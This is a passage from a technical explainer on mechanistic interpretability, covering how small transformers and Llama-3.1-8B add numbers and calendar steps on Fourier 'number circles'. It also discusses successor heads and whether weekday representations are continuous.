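Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer calculates such sums. They used a period of 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also added nearly all the other pairs correctly.

Let n be the period and w = 2π/n the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. To add a and b, the network does the following:

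1. It represents the two numbers as the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It multiplies their coordinates and combines the products to get the point at the angle of a + b:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. It gives each candidate answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc.

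The score is the dot product of the point from step 2 with the candidate's point on the circle. It reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct remainder, where the two points coincide. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this the clock method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), because people add hours on a clock face the same way.

Take Friday plus three, with a period of 7 and Monday as 0. Friday is 4, so its angle is 205.7 degrees and its point is (−0.901, −0.434). The step of three has an angle of 154.3 degrees and the point (−0.901, 0.434). Step 2 gives

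cos: (−0.901)(−0.901) − (−0.434)(0.434) = 0.812 + 0.188 = 1

sin: (−0.434)(−0.901) + (−0.901)(0.434) = 0.391 − 0.391 = 0.

The point (1, 0) is Monday's position. Monday therefore scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90.

In ordinary arithmetic, 4 + 3 = 7, and a second step must subtract 7 to reach Monday. The clock method doesn't need that step, because the two angles add to 360 degrees, which is the same position as 0. Likewise, Friday plus five gives 462.9 degrees, which has the same sine and cosine as 102.9 degrees, the angle for Wednesday.

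One circle is enough for a week, since the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. With a period of 113, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. Moving one place forward turns them by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees, respectively. Two numbers that are neighbours on one of these circles are usually far apart on the others. If the five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, while the next number up scores −1.97.

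Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the network's error significantly. Removing everything else from the scores reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. This is much stronger evidence than a plot of a circle because it covers how the network combines the two inputs as well as how it represents them.

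### Why the step is not an offset

Step 2 of the clock method is the rotation described earlier, through an angle wb set by the second input. Moving forward three days adds (1.90, 0.43) to Friday but (−1.90, 0.43) to Monday, so adding a fixed vector to the first input could not replace the rotation.

The network can still store "three" as a fixed vector, but it differs from the parallelogram model in how it combines that vector with the one for Friday. In the parallelogram model, the sum of the two vectors should lie near the answer, Monday. Here the sum of (−0.901, −0.434) and (−0.901, 0.434) is (−1.80, 0), which points directly away from Monday.

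### The pizza method

That sum is useful to a network that can process it further. A standard transformer can multiply its two inputs through attention, which weights the vector from one token by an amount that depends on other tokens. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with the attention weights held constant, so that attention could only add the vectors. These networks still learned addition modulo 59.

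Averaging the two vectors gives

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies at half the angle of the answer, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. The averages of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the pizza method its name.

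The network then has to double the angle, which also removes the difference between opposite slices. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17. Absolute values are easy to build from the ReLU operation, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained networks used more complicated combinations than this one, but the resulting score is approximately

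|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This score is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs. For Friday plus three, the average of the two points is (−0.901, 0), which lies at 180 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 360 degrees, which is Monday. Wednesday plus five is also Monday, but its two points are nearly opposite each other, so the scores for the possible answers are much closer together.

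| Candidate answer | Clock, either question | Pizza, Friday plus three | Pizza, Wednesday plus five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.20 |

The method fails completely when the two points are exactly opposite. On a month circle with January at 0 degrees, August is at 210 degrees and a step of one is at 30 degrees, so "one month after August" averages to the centre. "Two months after September" also averages to the centre, but has a different answer. Additional circles can solve this, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

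Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network with constant attention. With only one of its circles, the network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs, and it answered 32.8% of sums correctly overall. It reached 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. For each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

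### One method or two?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design could lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm. The later paper *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the boundary between such algorithms less clear by explaining how a network can obtain products without a separate multiplication step. If a neuron squares the sum of two waves, the result contains their product, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². The other terms are noise, most of which cancels when many neurons with evenly spread phases contribute to the answer.

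In their idealised network, which uses every frequency, the remaining noise creates two false peaks, at 2a and 2b. For Friday plus three, these are Tuesday (4 + 4 = 8) and Sunday (3 + 3 = 6), and each rises half as far above the other wrong answers as Monday, the correct answer, does. He et al. also took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the ReLU with other functions, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with an absolute value or a square. It fell to about 4% with x or x³, which flip sign when their input does. That is no better than guessing with their period of 23.

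In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both methods as versions of one strategy. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and the correct answer is the number that is in every group. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the period.

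In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, concluding that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm. They grouped the first layer of neurons after attention by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. These inputs would form a circle if attention had already rotated one number by the other, as in the clock method, but would fill a disc if it had only added the vectors. They found a disc in both the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, with two principal components explaining more than 99% of the variation. In both networks, the neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle, a pattern that was supposed to identify pizza networks.

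They repeated the comparison on hundreds of newly trained networks and used topology, the study of properties such as holes that survive stretching and bending, to tell discs from circles. Transformers with constant and with learned attention gave nearly identical results at every depth. In both kinds, a ring that represented the answer replaced the disc in later layers. A network that received the two vectors side by side, without adding them, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc.

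Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore say that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem alone does not establish this, because it assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which excludes the products that the clock method needs. The claim depends on their measurements, which show an exception. In networks with learned attention, some neurons also received a wave in a + b, so attention was doing a little of the multiplication. The differences between the two kinds of network were small on most measures but statistically significant, and one of the original tests for the pizza method still separated them fairly well on average.

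The evidence favours a shared method with some variation over two unrelated algorithms, but the question is not settled. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still describes the pizza as an alternative to the clock. The dispute is mostly about where the multiplication happens. The earlier tests by Nanda and colleagues on the final scores hold either way, because both methods score each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)) and wrap round without an extra step.

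### One task and one cycle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* notes that these results made rotation a natural hypothesis for how language models answer calendar questions. But Engels and colleagues point out that the earlier work covers only small models trained solely on modular arithmetic.

Even these models do not always form circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had number vectors that passed a strict test for circular structure, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks added.

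In a small network's task, every number is also a position on the same cycle, so the network can give "three" one fixed angle. A language model that used the clock method for calendar questions would need a different angle for each cycle. "Three" would be a turn of 154 degrees for weekdays, 90 degrees for months and 45 degrees for the hours of a day. The weekday circle gives angles for the day names, but not for the number words that specify the step.

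A language model has also learned ordinary addition, which none of these small networks needed. It could reuse that addition for both days and months, without a separate method for each cycle, but it would have to convert the total back to a day or month. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B further on month questions sharpened number features it already had, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal addition, whereas a clock for months would have a period of 12.

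## How Llama answers "six months after August"

*Arithmetic in the Wild* is the most detailed study of how a language model answers calendar questions. It concludes that Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The model adds by rotating points around the circles it uses to represent ordinary numbers, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than around the month circle, which has a period of 12.

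### Numbers as sets of circles

A Fourier feature with period T places the number n at an angle of 360n/T degrees. With a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share one position, because the position depends only on the last digit. With a period of 2, it depends only on whether the number is odd or even. A period of 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, but consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13 or 15. The circle for period 2 prevents this mistake because it places 14 directly opposite 13 and 15.

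Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such circles in three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also found a direction along which the numbers increase steadily. A circle combined with a line gives a helix, the shape of a coil spring, so they modelled the activation for a number a as

h = C·(a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …),

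where C is a fitted matrix and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test the formula, they replaced the activation at a number's token with the one the formula predicts and measured how much the score of the matching sum rose. In GPT-J, copying the real activation raised the score by up to 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, the first nine principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The formula worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number.

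Adding along a straight line, though seemingly simpler, requires extreme precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that matched GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The model's own mistakes also fit the circles. Over 70% of the wrong numbers it gave were off by exactly 10, so the last digit was right and the tens were wrong.

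All three models represented the total as a helix at the last token of the prompt, although the evidence was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by the clock method known from small networks, but they could not isolate the step that would multiply the sines and cosines.

### One question, step by step

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. For a prompt such as "What month is six months after August?", *Arithmetic in the Wild* gives evidence for the following sequence:

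1. At around layer 15, attention copies the step, six, to the last token of the prompt.
2. By layer 18, attention has also brought the start item, August, to the last token.
3. The MLP in layer 18 combines the two into the total, 14.
4. Later layers convert 14 to February.

January counts as 1 here, so August is 8, and adding six gives 14. This numbering is more than a convention, because the researchers recovered 14 from the model's activations, not the 13 that counting from 0 would give.

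On each number circle, the MLP only has to add two angles. The table shows the positions of the step, the start item, the total, April (4) and February (2).

| Period | Step, 6 | August, 8 | Total, 14 | April, 4 | February, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 72° | 36° |

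On the circle with a period of 10, the two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees. 14 and 4 have the same positions on the first three circles, so a model with only those circles couldn't determine whether the answer is February or April. It needs a longer period or some other record of the tens. A later step also has to convert the sum to a month, because the table shows that February and 14 have different positions on three of the four circles.

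### Locating the sum

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the addition happens. This method learns a small subspace of the activations that holds one part of the question. For example, to find the subspace for the start item, they run the model on "six months after October" and on "two months after April". They copy the first run's coordinates in the subspace into the second run, and adjust the subspace until the model answers December, which is two months after October.

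They repeated the search for each part of the question at every layer, using subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary sums. The table gives the share of new question pairs on which the copied coordinates changed the answer as predicted. For sums, the start item and the step are the two numbers being added.

| Task | Start item, just before the layer 18 MLP | Step, just before it | Answer, just after it |
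|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Sums | 62% | 64% | 97% |

Just after the MLP, the success rate for the start month falls by about 80 percentage points. The start month is then no longer available separately, as expected if the MLP had combined it with the step.

A search trained to change the answer can find subspaces that the model doesn't normally use, so high scores alone are weak evidence. Four separate searches, one for each task, pointed to the same MLP, which is stronger evidence. The searches used only questions that the model answered correctly, so their results are less informative about its mistakes.

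The answer's circle appears late, which fits this account. Probes like those of Engels and colleagues detected a circle for the start item at its own token across the layers, but reliably detected one for the answer at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP had combined the inputs. The probes covered only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle. But if the model found its answer by rotating the month circle, a circle should have been clearest at layer 18.

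### Moving totals between sums and months

If calendar questions and ordinary sums share a mechanism, a total from one should work in the other. The researchers ran the model on "6+8=" and copied the layer 18 activation into a month question. The model then tended to answer February, regardless of the question. It never answered 14, although the copied activation came from a prompt that contained no months. It converted different totals to months about as accurately as it normally answers month questions with those totals. For weekdays and hours, the copied total produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

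The reverse experiment is stronger evidence against rotation on the month circle. The researchers copied the result of a month question into an ordinary sum. When the result came from "six months after August", the model completed the sum with 14 or sometimes 114. Across all month questions, it gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never gave a month. The researchers suggest that calendar totals are too small to need a hundreds digit, so the copied activation leaves that digit unspecified.

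The totals also stayed distinct when they meant the same month. "Three months after June" and "nine months after December" are both September, the same point on a month circle, but the first produced 9 in the ordinary sum and the second produced 21. At layer 18, then, the model hasn't yet removed the multiples of 12.

This delay also helps explain the model's mistakes. With steps of up to 24 months, it correctly answered every question with a total of 12 or less, but only 55% of those with higher totals. A rotation would treat "four months after January" and "four months after November" alike, because the circle has no first month. Higher totals also tend to involve longer steps, which are probably rarer in text, so the gap alone is not conclusive. But when the researchers copied the result from a question the model had got wrong into an ordinary sum, the sum gave the correct total in 63%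 of trials. "Twenty months after October", for example, could produce 30 even though the model had failed to convert 30 to June.

The results for weekdays are harder to interpret. Copying weekday questions into sums gave totals that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, the researchers got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing how the model behaved, and they call the picture "messy". One possible reason is that people number the months far more consistently than the days of the week when they write. Dates such as 14/8 use 8 for August, while some calendars start the week on Sunday and others on Monday.

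### Steering with features learned from sums

The copying experiments moved whole subspaces, so they don't show whether the number circles carry the total. To test the circles directly, the researchers trained probes on ordinary sums to read the sine and cosine of the total for every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and reasonably well for longer ones. The researchers kept 50 and 100 from the longer periods. When they applied these probes to calendar questions, they found the same decimal circles.

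They then used the probes to change the total. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so the model should answer July. When the researchers moved the activation to the position for 6 on several circles at once, the model's output shifted to June. On average, this worked for months, weekdays and hours, even though they had fitted the probes only to sums.

However, the positions had to be ten times as far from the centre as in a normal run. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The month targets ran only from 1 to 12, so the test did not cover how Llama converts higher totals. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose staff took part in the study, published a plain account of it, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" because the steering had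 to be so strong.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, points to the same gap. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of the paper's month questions, which had steps of up to 95 months. Training it on the right answers for totals up to 24 raised this to 71.9%. The researchers then tried training that only moved the start month and the step closer to their ideal positions on the decimal circles (6 for June, for example), without scoring the model's answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%.

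This is good evidence that the decimal features matter for month questions. But when the researchers copied the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no better. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. The training had therefore improved accuracy partly by changing something other than the circles.

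### The 28 neurons

The researchers also identified which parts of the layer 18 MLP do the adding. Each neuron in this MLP has three vectors. It takes the dot product of the activation h with a gate vector g and with an up vector u, multiplies the results, and uses the product to scale an output vector d. The MLP's output is the sum over all its neurons:

MLP(h) = Σ SiLU(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h)dᵢ,

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU.

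For each neuron, they measured how much of its output vector lay within the subspace that holds the answer to an ordinary sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. By the same measure, 16 neurons mattered for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except one of the neurons for hours.

The next table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers set neurons in this MLP to zero. The calendar questions have steps of up to one full cycle.

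| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The rest of the model was intact in every case, so the 28 neurons are not a complete circuit, but they account for most of this MLP's contribution to the task. Removing them also lowered accuracy on every alternative wording the researchers tried. The calendar scores still stayed well above guessing, so the model must have other ways to reach some of the answers.

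The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". Each group writes its output to the number circle with the same period. On the circle for period 5, the output vectors of six neurons add up to a vector that points roughly to the remainder when the total is divided by 5.

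About 17 of the 28 neurons handle the two inputs separately when answering questions about hours. In one neuron with a period of 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up vector responds when the step leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Multiplying the two responses combines the starting hour with the step. The clock method needs such products, and a gated MLP can compute them directly. In ordinary sums, however, the gate and up vectors of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so one simple formula is unlikely to describe every case.

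Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers removed just these two, probability moved from the right month to the months on either side. One would expect this if the circles with longer periods gave only an approximate total and the circle with period 2 ruled out the neighbouring months.

The set of 28 neurons is probably missing some with long periods. When the researchers kept only those 28, most of the additional errors on sums occurred when both numbers were large. The evidence is therefore stronger for how the model finds the last digit than for how it tracks the tens. For weekdays, they steered only with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish a total of 4 (Thursday) from 14 (Sunday).

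### Reading one circle and adding on others

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answer by moving the start day on the weekday circle. They made that change at the word "Monday" in early layers, and the addition happens later, at the last token.

The model can therefore read the start item from the circle and add the step elsewhere. This explanation combines results from different models, since Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the decimal addition is known only from Llama-3.1-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used probes to confirm that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle at the start item, but did not repeat Engels and colleagues' interventions on that model.

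Because the model adds on number circles, it also doesn't need a separate angle for "three" on each calendar circle. On a number circle with a period of 10, "three" is a turn of 108 degrees in every task, so the model can use the same 28 neurons for all of them. Goodfire suggests that training favours this reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters for many related tasks.

It is less clear how the model converts August to 8. A linear read-out from a flat month circle could not produce the decimal features, because it could not separate odd months from even ones. The model could use the smaller planes in which the month loop bends, or an MLP could convert the month non-linearly. When Engels and colleagues specified a new start item by only two coordinates, a model that adds in decimal would have needed the non-linear conversion.

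The researchers observed the final conversion of 14 to February but did not analyse how it works. They also tested only forward steps. "Four months before July" would require subtraction, and "how many months is it from July to September?" would require finding the step instead of the resulting month. The model might handle either differently.

### Successor heads

A model may not need to add when the question asks for the next day. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the one after it, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" or "1" into "2". An attention head is one of several units in an attention block, and it applies a fixed matrix to what it copies. They called a head a successor head if it gave the right next item for more than half the tokens in eight kinds of sequence. They found such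 heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Dai's theorem does not rule out a successor head, because the head uses a matrix. But a matrix that fits seven days is not evidence of a rotation. The more notable result is that the same matrix also works for months, letters and numbers.

Gould and colleagues looked for the reason in the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP and found ten features, each for one possible last digit of an item's position in its sequence. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". A probe trained on numerals gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as number words, months and days. These features resemble the decimal code in Llama-3.1-8B and show that months and numbers can share a representation in a model even for a task as simple as finding the next item.

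The results are again weaker for weekdays. The probe was wrong about Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and swapping one last-digit feature for another failed to change the successor head's output for days, so the head must use other information about them. For months, the swap worked in 53% of cases when the new digit was higher than the old one, and much less often when it was lower.

The head can also be important in ordinary text. In 64 passages that continued a numbered list, it contributed more to the correct next number than any other head in the model. But Gould and colleagues did not test Llama-3.1-8B, and finding the next item doesn't directly help with "six months after August". If Llama-3.1-8B has such a head, it could account for some of the questions the model still answers after losing the 28 neurons, particularly those with a step of one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* does not report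 whether the model still answers those questions more often than questions with larger steps.

### Evidence from other models

Tests on other models cover only parts of this account. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions about months, days and clock times. They changed the start item or the step by adding the difference between the average activations for two values. This shifted the answer when they did it in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Changing the answer directly at the last token worked in roughly the last third. All three models thus seem to process the question first and form the answer later, but the same pattern could appear whether a model rotates a circle of months or looks up the answer in a stored table.

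There is also evidence that models reuse other mechanisms. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found that the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses the same components to track how many tokens remain before a target in different tasks, such as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words and formatting a table. This makes a shared adder more plausible, although the study did not involve calendars.

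The number circles may matter less in other models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary addition and subtraction in a newer model, Google's Gemma 4 12B. They used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answer, then kept only the 11 that most closely matched Fourier features. These recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

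Part of this difference may come from how the models write numbers. Gemma produces one digit at a time, while Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for every number up to 999. Juan and colleagues also measured Gemma late, at layer 43 of 48, when it is already preparing the first digit. Gemma might still convert months to numbers and add them, but its addition would probably not rely on a few clean circles as Llama's does. None of these studies tests whether a model other than Llama-3.1-8B computes 14 as an intermediate step in getting from August to February.

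## Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle is continuous, but a week has only seven named days. The positions between days could represent something, such as late Monday evening or doubt about whether an event falls on Monday or Tuesday. Alternatively, the model may have seven separate states that happen to lie around a circle. Engels and colleagues noted that their first plots looked like this, with the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon and nothing between the corners.

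The answer matters for any intervention that moves an activation gradually around the circle. Gupta and colleagues argue that the circle is continuous only if activations between two days occur naturally and affect the model's output as an intermediate value would.

### Very early and very late

To look for activations between those of neighbouring days, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days. They projected the activations from layer 30, near the end of the model, onto the first two principal components of the activations for the day names alone. "Very early" moved each day towards the one before it, and "very late" moved it towards the one after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

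Their definition of a two-dimensional feature does not require continuity, but they thought continuity would strengthen their case because points between the days would lower the mixture index and make the circle look more like a representation of time.

The shifts are in the expected direction, but the only evidence is a plot. It doesn't show whether phrases unrelated to time would move the days just as far, or whether the model uses the shifts.

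### A smooth curve through the averages

In May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues made a fuller case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where it represents the answer rather than the start day. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points for the weekdays and twelve for the months. Then they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, that passes through these points and closes into a loop.

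They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each weekday output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The distance between two such lists, p and q, is the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that do not overlap.

For example, suppose a model always gives the right day a probability of 80% and each neighbouring day 10%. Its output for Wednesday is then 0.66 from its output for Thursday, 0.95 from Friday's and 1 from Saturday's. The direct distance soon stops growing, but the distance along a curve through the outputs increases with every day.

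The table shows how closely two kinds of distance between activations matched the distance along the output curve. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The letter and age questions involve sequences that do not loop.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

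The 0.99 correlation for weekdays is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. If the days were evenly spaced on both curves, the distance along either curve would be proportional to the number of days, and the correlation would be 1 regardless of what lay between them. The comparison also included four points between each of the 21 pairs of days, so 84 of its 91 points came from the fitted curves and only seven were averages of real activations.

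The straight-line figures are more informative about the shape. If the points were evenly spread on a flat circle, straight-line distances would correlate at about 0.98 with distances around it. These figures are lower, which suggests that the loops bend or have uneven gaps. This is consistent with the bends that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral.

*CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), a small independent replication, found both loops in Gemma 2 2B. The gaps between neighbouring days were uneven, ranging from 5% to 25% of the loop for activations and from 10% to 18% for outputs, so the close match in Llama may not hold in other models.

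### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft and colleagues then used the curve for steering. For each ordered pair of days, they replaced the activation at the last token with 50 successive points on a path from the first day's average activation to the second's. They did this once along the curve and once along a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions.

Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues call these jumps "teleportation". Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows that the straight path from Monday to Friday also leads the model to predict words that are not days.

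To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers found the closest point q on the output curve for each steered output p. They summed −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) along the path, so a lower total means the outputs stayed closer to those the model gives without steering. The totals for weekdays were 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and for months they were 0.36 and 1.09.

Another difference is that curved steering changed only the first 64 principal components of the activation, while straight-line steering replaced all of it. This probably mattered little for weekdays, because the activations from 49 questions can vary along at most 48 directions, which 64 components would cover.

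A test in the opposite direction gives better evidence for the curve. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and did not use the activation curve, yet the path it found bent towards that curve. On a measure where 1 means a path lies exactly on the activation curve, the optimised path scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for the straight line.

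In *MAxBench*, a wider benchmark, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) steered neutral prompts with points sampled all along such curves, including between the days. Where curved steering could be applied, it was again competitive with the best of the ten methods they compared. But the benchmark measures whether the resulting text is about the concept and covers its full range, so a point halfway between two days can score well without meaning anything halfway between them.

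### Seven steps from layer 2

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve, which they call a ring, at a different place in the model. They used the activation at the day's own token in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." To move the activation a to a new position on the ring, they replaced it with

a + σ(u) − c,

where c is the average for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point on the ring at position u. They then moved around the ring in equal steps and measured the effect at the full stop that ends the sentence.

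Moving the activation changed the later layers and the output very little near each day but quickly between two days, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast became sharper in later layers. When the researchers steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

They also calculated how strongly layer 28 responds to very small changes at layer 2. These responses form a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry is the change in one coordinate at layer 28 per unit of change in one coordinate at layer 2. The next table gives the response between the days divided by the response at the days, so 1 means no difference.

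| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large only for movement along the ring. When all directions are combined, as in the map of seven spokes described earlier, the difference is 12% in Llama and almost zero in GPT-2 XL.

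The researchers tested whether the seven steps appear only because the model has seven day names to choose from. They removed the weekday names and their variants from the output and measured again. The effect became smaller, but the seven peaks between the days remained. These peaks also appeared in random sets of other words.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering at the word "Monday" in layer 2 again gave steps, while steering at the answer's token in layer 28 gave a smooth change. The two groups therefore agree on the measurements, but they looked at different tokens and layers and disagree about which of these reveals how the model represents a day.

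### Clock time

If positions on the ring represented continuous time, a day would span about 51 degrees and an hour about 2 degrees. A difference of ten hours should then move an activation by more than 20 degrees.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that combined 22 clock times with each day of the week. As in the test with "very early" and "very late", early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

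The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. That plane contained 0.2% of the variation between the average activations for different hours.

An intervention confirmed that the model makes little or no use of the small shifts within the plane. The researchers took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the expected hour from the model's probabilities for 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the expected hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. On a continuous ring, moving halfway between two days would correspond to 12 hours.

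They then made changes of the same size outside the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones. These moved the expected hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So the test could detect an effect on the hour, but moving along the ring had almost none. This is strong evidence against reading the early and late shifts as a continuous clock, at least in Llama.

### Doubt between two days

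A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean that the model is unsure which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They measured the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

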